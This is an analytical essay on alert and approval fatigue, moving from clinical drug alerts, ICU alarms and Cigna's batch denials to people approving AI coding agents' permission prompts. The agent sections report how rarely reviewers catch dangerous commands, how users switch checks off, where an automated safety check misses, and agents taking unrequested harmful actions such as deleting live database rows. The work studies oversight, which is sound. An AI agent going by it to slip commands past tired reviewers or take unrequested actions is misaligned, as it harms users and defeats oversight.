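Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues that put the rate at 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 studies, most of them more recent.

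The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate varied even more, from 29% to 100%. A study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues shows how much that share depends on the kind of alert. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, the study covered 157,483 alerts on about two million drug orders, and 53% of the overrides were appropriate. The first two columns below give the study's rates as Poly and colleagues report them, and the other two are calculated from those rates.

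| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 1,000 alerts | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 62 | 78% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 51 | 93% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 482 | 30% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 530 | 43% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 686 | 24% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they wrongly overrode eleven times as many kidney alerts. The figures in the last column are upper bounds, because they are calculated as if every accepted alert was correct. Clinicians stopped at most 24% of the orders that the kidney alerts rightly flagged, and their true hit rate could be much lower for any of the five alert types.

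The experts in each study judged overrides against that study's own criteria, which were based on guidelines, earlier research and clinical experience. Two people judging the same override usually agreed, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But different studies may not have used the same standard. The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate was 0% in one study and 84% in another. One of clinicians' most common reasons for overriding was "will monitor". In many of the studies this counted as a good reason, but Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that the monitoring took place.

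Patients do seem to be harmed more often after overrides that the experts labeled inappropriate. In one of the intensive-care studies in the review, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Most inappropriate overrides still led to no identified injury, so a clinician who makes one will usually see nothing go wrong.

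### Bad alerts and poor attention

An override rate depends on how good the alerts are and how carefully clinicians read them. Knowing what share of the overrides were appropriate still doesn't separate the two, because that share leaves out the alerts clinicians accepted.

Suppose clinicians override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and experts find that 80% of those overrides were appropriate. The clinicians have approved 720 safe orders and 180 dangerous ones. If all 100 alerts they accepted were correct, they denied 36% of the dangerous orders and none of the safe ones, so they could distinguish between the two to some degree. But if only 20 of the 100 were correct, they denied 10% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones, and their d′ was zero. The override rate and the share of appropriate overrides are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires judging the accepted alerts as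 well.

Some alerts are plainly poor. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examines 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88% of them. When pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2%. Almost half of the alerts concerned the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software searched for conflicting drugs over too long a period and didn't account for facts about the patient, such as heart measurements, that would have ruled out a danger.

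In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The doctor had not acted in any of those cases, but this makes the doctors look worse than they were. An alert no longer called for action if the doctor had already dealt with the problem, so the count covers only the problems doctors missed.

Removing poor alerts can lower the override rate even if no one's attention changes. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. At the original rate, pharmacists accepted 7 of every 100 alerts. If the hospital retired 50 that they had always overridden, they would accept 7 of the remaining 50, and the override rate would be 86%. They would also have 50 fewer alerts to dismiss.

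### Repeated alerts

Clinicians call their declining response to frequent alerts "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two explanations. One is overload, where people receive too many uninformative alerts to pick out the ones that matter. The other is desensitization, where each alert works best when it is new and then loses its effect, much as in the habituation experiments.

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. The records included 326,203 alerts about allergies and drug interactions, and about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine. Accepting a reminder usually starts an action rather than stopping one, so the reminders resemble an approval gate less closely than the alerts do.

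The results for reminders supported the overload explanation. Clinicians' acceptance rate fell by about 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. Acceptance showed no clear difference with the number of patients or visits a clinician had.

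Clinicians were more likely to override a repeated alert if they had overridden it the first time. They overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it at first, and 52% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, so the 99.9% is less striking than it looks. A doctor who has decided that a patient tolerates two drugs together learns little from the same alert at the next renewal, so overriding it again may be sensible. Nobody judged whether each alert was right, so we can't tell from the records how often overriding a repeat was sensible.

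Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians became desensitized to six newly introduced reminders. The acceptance rate peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who typically saw more than 4,000 reminders a year may have grown used to the format long before these six appeared. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

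Timing could also have reduced acceptance. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared then, because they had opened the chart for another purpose. Some also said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on the alerts. Asking reviewers how fatigued they feel may therefore miss those who no longer read the requests.

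That weakens the self-reports in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review that describes a study of British hospitals. Nurses in the study who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts also overrode a higher share of them, but they may have had sicker patients or worse alerts.

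### Alarms at the bedside

At the bedside, this problem is called alarm fatigue: staff stop responding properly to alarms because so many are false or irrelevant. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe a widely reported death in 2010. A patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

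Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of the 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using the stored heart traces and other signals, and found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms, but the false-alarm rate was high among the other patients too. Even if every alarm from that patient was false, about 80% of the rest were false.

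The share of false alarms varied from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for a kind of slow heartbeat. Some patients set off alarms by moving, for instance while brushing their teeth. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity from seven angles, called leads, but displayed only two. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one lead was clear enough to reveal the error, and that lead was often not one of the two displayed.

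A true alarm may also require no action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. They were among about 3,500 alarms for the same rhythm, so about one alarm in 300 signalled a sustained emergency.

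Some of the burden came from settings that staff could have changed. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of 130 to 135. The monitor, whose limit was set at 130, produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the alarm for the irregular rhythm, which staff already knew about. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a newer review, describes a study in which alarm fatigue and false alarms both declined after nurses were trained to manage alarms and adjust them to each patient.

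False and unnecessary alarms are also common outside intensive care. Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and his colleagues reviewed video from patients' rooms and found that nearly all alarms on regular units needed no action, according to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015).

In a later study by Bonafide and colleagues, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The nurses had not stopped paying attention to alarms altogether, since they responded almost nine times as fast to the lethal-rhythm alarm.

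Their response time also rose by 15% with every hour of the shift, which would double it in about five hours if the increases compound. Tiredness could explain this, but so could the unfinished tasks that pile up during a shift. Bonafide and colleagues suspect that long-term exposure to needless alarms matters more than recent exposure. If they are right, a short break wouldn't restore a nurse's response time, and a quiet week might not either.

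Newer devices have not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive effects and 4 found mixed effects. In some hospitals, staff switched the alarms off because they knew from experience that nurses couldn't keep up with them.

### Severity tiers and hard stops

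If clinicians learn from poor alerts to ignore good ones, hospitals could make the most serious alerts look different. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose ordering systems used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one hospital sorted its alerts into tiers by severity. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

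A tier label tells clinicians which orders are the most dangerous, and a good reviewer should be more willing to deny those. But people given a free choice rarely all choose the same thing, so a rate of exactly 100% may mean that the system left clinicians no way to proceed past a top-tier alert. If so, the result shows that the software can block an order, but not whether clinicians judged better. The comparison also covers only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways, and an acceptance rate doesn't measure how many of the blocked orders were safe.

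An alert that a clinician can't override is called a hard stop. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that came close to one and ended the trial early because the alert was harming patients. *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions* explains that the alert kept doctors from prescribing a drug that some patients needed immediately, so those patients got it late.

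A clinician can't override a hard stop, so every mistaken alert becomes a false alarm by the gate. The harm depends on what the blocked action was for. The earlier examples assumed that wrongly denying an agent's action costs $20, which is reasonable if a developer only loses a few minutes. Denying a patient an urgent drug could do as much harm as the interaction the alert was meant to prevent, and the best criterion would then shift a long way towards approval. An agent's actions can also be urgent, such as shutting off a server during an attack, and a rule that blocks the command outright could do more damage than the command.

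Research since then has not settled whether either approach works. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* reports that tiered alerts, required justifications for overriding serious alerts, and software that learns which alerts to suppress have each proved feasible at single sites. Feasibility at single sites is much weaker evidence than improved patient safety across many hospitals would be.

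The quality of the studies is also a problem. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only 2 of 13 randomized trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies accounted for the time of year. With an alert like the flu vaccine reminder, a seasonal fall in acceptance can look like clinicians losing interest.

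### Batch sign-offs at Cigna

Drug alerts and bedside alarms give clinicians a chance to use their judgement, but former employees of the American health insurer Cigna said it built a process for reviewing claims that did not. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, reporting with The Capitol Forum, found that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

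The system, PXDX, compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna would cover it for. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without ever seeing the patients' records. One doctor described clicking "submit" to deny 50 claims in ten seconds.

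Here the software proposed to refuse payment, so a doctor who signed was approving the refusal. A doctor who signs every denial adds no information about which claims deserve payment, and the doctor's responsibility for the outcome is zero by Douer and Meyer's measure. Even a rested, conscientious doctor could not have done better in 1.2 seconds without the file.

One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in two months, too many for one person to really review. At 1.2 seconds each, that takes about 40 hours. At one minute each, it would have taken more than 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

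Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" to describe the process as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, but it repeatedly declined to answer further questions. It stressed that the reviews happened after patients had received care and so affected only who paid. A former Cigna executive found the explanation about faster payment hard to believe, because the company had been paying these claims before it introduced the system.

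Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, defended it on grounds of cost. Reviewing and denying a claim by hand could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay the claim. He said the list identified claims that the company had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one individually would mean hiring many more doctors. This is a reasonable argument for an automatic rule, but not for adding a doctor's signature, which makes the rule's output look like a medical judgement.

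At least one denial under the rule was clearly wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for a man with bone pain whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

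Neither one case nor the number of successful appeals can show how often the rule was wrong. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If people with wrongly denied claims appealed at that rate, 95% of the wrong denials would never be appealed.

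## How well people review the actions of AI agents

Two tests published within days of each other in August 2026 measured how often people stop an AI agent's dangerous commands. People denied about 14% of the dangerous commands they saw in an experiment by Anthropic, while players caught about two-thirds in a browser game that imitated the same kind of approve-or-deny prompt.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

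Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

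The testers denied the command 143 times, a hit rate of 13.6%. With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table of how often both, only one, or neither blocked the command.

| | Tester denied | Tester approved |
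|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers denied 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the check failed.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% doesn't show how attention was spread among them. One tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none, or all of them may have read about one prompt in seven. An employer could pick out good reviewers only in the first case.

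### The missing false-alarm rate

Anthropic didn't publish how often the testers denied safe commands, so nobody can calculate their d′. If they denied 13.6% of safe commands, the same share as of dangerous ones, their verdicts didn't distinguish between the two. If they denied only one safe command in a thousand, their d′ was about 2.0, slightly above the 1.9 of the reviewer in the earlier examples, but they needed very strong evidence before denying a command.

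In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. Nearly all of the actions in those prompts are presumably safe, so 3% is a reasonable stand-in for a false-alarm rate, for illustration. Combined with the testers' hit rate, it gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a criterion of 1.5. If 1% of actions were dangerous, each verdict would provide about 0.0015 bits, roughly a tenth of what the reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 provides. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer with a d′ of 0.8 would deny 14 of the 100 dangerous ones and 297 of the 9,900 safe ones.

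The borrowed rate comes from different people doing different work, and users also reject commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a change of plan. The d′ of 0.8 is therefore only an example of what the result could mean.

The testers denied about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate, but the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people, and someone who approves everything instantly gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them.

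Even if the same people did get worse, either a lower d′ or a higher criterion could explain it. d′ would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.2 if the false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, but would have stayed at 0.9 if that rate fell to 0.5%.

### Testers with little to lose

The test environment probably made people more willing to approve. A command that wipes a disposable project does the tester no harm, so even a fully informed reviewer might have approved some of these commands. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of developers said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

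Other features of the experiment could have made the testers more careful than ordinary users. They knew someone was evaluating them, and each saw a clearly dangerous command within one session, probably much more often than most developers do. It is hard to say which influence was stronger.

The testers' expertise also matters, because a professional tester who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a dangerous command even when reading it closely. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of a chart reproduced in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

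The 89% is uncertain too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports a test of an earlier version of the check on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. That mistake should be rarer in the experiment than in real work, because a command that researchers insert into someone else's session has little to do with what the user asked for.

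Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in its announcement that it was making auto mode the default, which also promotes auto mode as a way to get more work out of its models. That isn't a reason to disbelieve the counts, and small flaws in the design couldn't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. But the announcement doesn't list the commands or include safe but alarming ones for comparison, and an outside group would need both to repeat the test properly. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, found it believable that the check beats constant human approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

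### Prompts that users approve or switch off

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% it reported in March. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. It may be right, but a good reviewer would also approve nearly all of the prompts, because most are routine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings at the time asked about every file write and every shell command. The rise in approvals doesn't show that people became less careful, because the users in manual mode and the commands that trigger prompts may both have changed. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything it proposes.

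As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The two are nearly equivalent, because a rule that allows any Python command approves `python setup.py` whatever the file contains. It isn't clear whether the two percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users had given up review of the commands most able to do damage. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

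About 62% of users had also turned the prompts off more directly, at some point switching to the mode that skips permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. If reviewers in the other 75% deny 13.6% of dangerous commands, and dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, the prompts would stop about 10% of them overall. That share would be lower after counting the commands that the broad rules let through. Some of the sessions without prompts probably run in isolated containers, where a bad command can do less harm, so the actual loss of protection may be smaller.

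Users who switch off prompts can still be supervising the agent. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), the rate of full automatic approval was about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% among those with at least 750. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. However, an agent that runs without stopping also does more in each turn, which alone gives its user more to interrupt.

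Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. A third of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. But 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, though the testers' record with clearly dangerous commands gives some reason to doubt this. If they do, a reviewer's attention to routine requests is a poor guide to how they treat alarming ones.

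### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

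Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of such actions at every other level of severity that Anthropic checked.

This evidence has an advantage over the experiment because the harm was real and people were working on their own projects. But users chose their mode, so the two groups of sessions may have differed from the start. In March, Anthropic had told users that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual mode for their riskiest work, where a mistake is most likely to reach a live database.

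The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each end in serious unintended harm. Suppose the systems flag all the harmful sessions, along with 937 harmless ones in manual mode and 2,537 in auto mode, perhaps because longer unattended runs trigger more warnings. The rate of harm among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. The figures could equally understate auto mode's advantage for each action, since a longer session gives an agent more chances to do damage.

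The comparison also doesn't isolate the reviewer's judgement. Auto mode suspends the broad rules that let any Python command run, while manual mode keeps them, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt. In those cases the user's mistake was writing the rule weeks earlier, and reading the prompts more closely wouldn't have helped.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

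Human reviewers looked much better in Scale X's browser game *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, which gives players 60 seconds to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

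About 7% of players approved every command. If the average miss rate includes them, the other players caught about 71% of threats. Thirty-five percent of players caught every threat, which was easier than it sounds because a play averaged ten decisions and so only three or four threats. Only 21% caught every threat and blocked no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Players were much better at recognising destruction than theft.

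| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running hostile code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | Reading the file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of developers said they would never let an agent have sensitive data. But players in the game approved more than a third of the commands to access sensitive files such as password files. These commands may look harmless because reading a file changes nothing on the machine.

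The command that players missed most was `npm run analyze`, which 65% approved. It runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script quietly sent data to an outside server. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out. Unlike a reviewer who sees only `python3 setup.py`, they could see the script's contents in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Many presumably didn't read them, although a minute left little time to do so.

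Players also blocked many safe commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete the `dist` folder, which holds files that the next build recreates, and 43% of requests to shut down whatever was using a local port. They also blocked 59% of requests to fetch packages from a company's internal server. These were among the commands that players most often got wrong. Wauters doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the whole game, so the game's d′ is unknown too.

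Players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a user's shell settings, 46% of the time. This command had no right answer because it is dangerous only if the developer keeps passwords in that file, and some do. A real reviewer would know whether their own file contained passwords, but players of the game didn't have that information, and participants in Anthropic's experiment largely lacked it too.

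Misses fell over the first few commands and rose again near the end of a play. Wauters suggests that players may have been tired or hurrying to beat the clock. A minute seems too short for the kind of fatigue that builds up over a working day.

### Studies that measured both rates

Two smaller studies from 2026 report how often people denied safe actions as well as dangerous ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people who don't work in software approved or denied each of 18 actions during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The hit rate was 60%, as mentioned earlier, and the false-alarm rate was 5.9%, which gives a d′ of 1.8. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision.

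The participants' hit rate depended heavily on one action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. Excluding that action, the hit rate was 68%. Only seven participants let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. Eleven or 12 participants approved each of the other five actions, which included reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

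The second study is the comparison of approval screens by Hossain and colleagues. The table sets both beside the two larger tests.

| Setting | Dangerous share of requests | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding sessions | One request per session | 13.6% | Not published | Unknown |
| Browser game | About 34% | About 66% | Not published | Unknown |
| Simulated day of errands | 39% | 60% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
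| Malicious workflows, plainest prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Malicious workflows, richest prompt | 50% | 76% | 14% | 1.8 |

When at least a third of the requests were dangerous, people denied between 45% and 76% of the dangerous ones. The denial rate for Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous request among many safe ones, was far outside that range.

### Explaining the gap

Fatigue can explain only a little of the difference, because testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session still denied it only 17% of the time. The difficulty of the commands makes the difference even harder to explain. Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, and players in the game stopped 88% of the obviously destructive ones.

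Rarity probably explains a good part of the gap. In Fleck and Mitroff's picture searches, making targets rare raised the criterion by about 0.8. A shift of that size would reduce the game's hit rate from 66% to about 35%. This is only a rough guide, because the searches were a different task and the testers' exact prevalence is unknown. Still, it suggests that rarity alone could produce about half the gap on the d′ scale.

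The rest may come from what people thought their task was. The game's instructions were to look for threats. Players earned points for finding them, and the game froze for a few seconds after a mistake. Anthropic's testers had coding tasks to finish, and nobody had told them that the prompts mattered. To them a prompt was an interruption, as it probably is to a developer at work.

Some evidence suggests that people check an agent's work more carefully just after seeing it fail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers each used a coding agent for six short tasks. Some of the agent's solutions visibly failed the automatic tests, and others had silent defects that the tests missed. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. This may mean that a single correct solution undoes most of the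 caution a failure creates, but the second figure comes from only six people, and participants were no better overall at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

In the same experiment, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), although they did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those 65, the extra checks were only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in 5 of those they didn't recognize what it meant. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants had several minutes per task to review finished code, and a permission prompt gives a reviewer much less to work with.

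So neither 14% nor 66% is a good estimate of the hit rate for a developer at work. Dangerous commands are rarer there than in either test, and the prompts continue for months, both of which should lower the hit rate. But developers know their own projects and have something to lose, which should raise it. A better estimate would have to come from test cases planted in ordinary work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes this, along with tracking whether people take longer over more complicated requests. The operator would also need to plant safe commands that look alarming, because otherwise the test would again measure the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate.

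## Answers richer than yes or no

A reviewer who could answer "probably fine, but check the folder name" would report more than one who can only approve or deny. But reviewers can report only what they have noticed. The data-processing inequality implies that a reviewer's choice can't carry more information about danger than the suspicion it is based on, however many answers are available. If Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command because they hadn't read it, a ten-point scale would not have added any information about the danger.

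Richer answers can help a reviewer who notices more than they can report by approving or denying. Some also require the reviewer to look at the evidence again before answering, which may help them notice more.

### What a yes-or-no cut discards

A reviewer who approves two requests gives both the same verdict, even if one looked harmless and the other came close to a denial. This loss of information is easiest to calculate when the evidence is weak, meaning that d′ is close to zero.

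Suppose the two bell curves of suspicion from signal detection theory each have a standard deviation of 1. Let φ(c) be the height of a standard bell curve at the criterion c, and Φ(c) the area to the left of c. The two curves almost coincide, so the reviewer approves a share of about Φ(c) of each kind of action.

If the reviewer reported their exact suspicion, the average report would be d′ higher for dangerous actions than for safe ones, and the reports would have a variance of 1. With a yes-or-no verdict, the corresponding difference is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This is about φ(c)d′, because moving the curve to the right by d′ carries a strip of width d′ and height φ(c) past the criterion. The verdict has a variance of Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c)).

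For weak evidence, mutual information is proportional to the squared difference divided by the variance. That is d′² for the exact report and φ(c)²d′²/[Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))] for the verdict. The constant of proportionality is p(1 − p)/(2 ln 2) in both cases, where p is the prevalence, so it cancels along with d′:

share of information kept = φ(c)² / [Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))]

| Share of actions denied | Information kept by the verdict |
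|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 3% | 16% |
| 1% | 7% |

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. At that rate, when the evidence is weak, it would take about six verdicts to convey as much as one exact report of the reviewer's suspicion. This is because nearly all the variation in suspicion falls below the threshold for denial, where every verdict is an approval.

These percentages overstate the loss when the evidence is stronger. At a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 who denies 3% of actions keeps about 27% of the information. The reviewer in the earlier examples, with a d′ of 1.9, keeps about two-thirds, because each verdict carries 0.016 bits and an exact report would carry 0.024. The formula also assumes that the evidence follows bell curves. If a command either looks dangerous or doesn't, with nothing in between, a yes-or-no answer can keep all the information.

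The program must still either run the command or not, so the recovered information is useful only if it affects that decision. An operator could treat a hesitant approval as a denial when the command touches a live database and as an approval when it touches a scratch folder. The operator would then be applying a criterion to the reviewer's judgement, set according to how much harm a mistake would do.

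### Confidence ratings

The simplest graded answer is a verdict with a confidence rating. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 sees 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and marks each verdict "sure" or "unsure".

| Answer | Dangerous actions | Safe actions | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny, sure | 30 | 76 | 28% |
| Deny, unsure | 30 | 419 | 7% |
| Approve, unsure | 30 | 2,165 | 1.4% |
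| Approve, sure | 10 | 7,240 | 0.14% |

Counting only the sure denials gives one point on the reviewer's ROC curve, with a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Adding the unsure denials, and then the unsure approvals, gives this reviewer's other two points in the earlier table. One batch of rated verdicts therefore gives all three points, which would otherwise take three batches under different instructions.

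The four answers carry 0.022 bits per action, about 90% of what an exact report would carry, so a hundred-point scale could add very little, even if the reviewer used it perfectly.

This assumes that people know when they might be wrong. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes measuring that knowledge as the mutual information between a person's confidence and whether their answer was right:

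information in confidence = H(right or wrong) − H(right or wrong, given confidence)

He illustrates it with an experiment by Shekhar and Rahnev, in which 20 people judged whether a faint striped patch tilted left or right and rated their confidence. Dividing one participant's ratings on the easiest patches into high and low gives these counts.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 415 | 5 |
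| Low confidence | 440 | 138 |

The participant was right 86% of the time, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about any one answer. Knowing their confidence reduced this by 0.094 bits, or about a sixth. High-confidence answers were right 99% of the time, but low confidence was much less informative, since 76% of those answers were also right.

A reviewer's confidence can be accurate on average without helping to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Dayan compares this to a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. In the same way, a reviewer who said "99% sure this is safe" about every request would be well calibrated if 99% of requests were safe.

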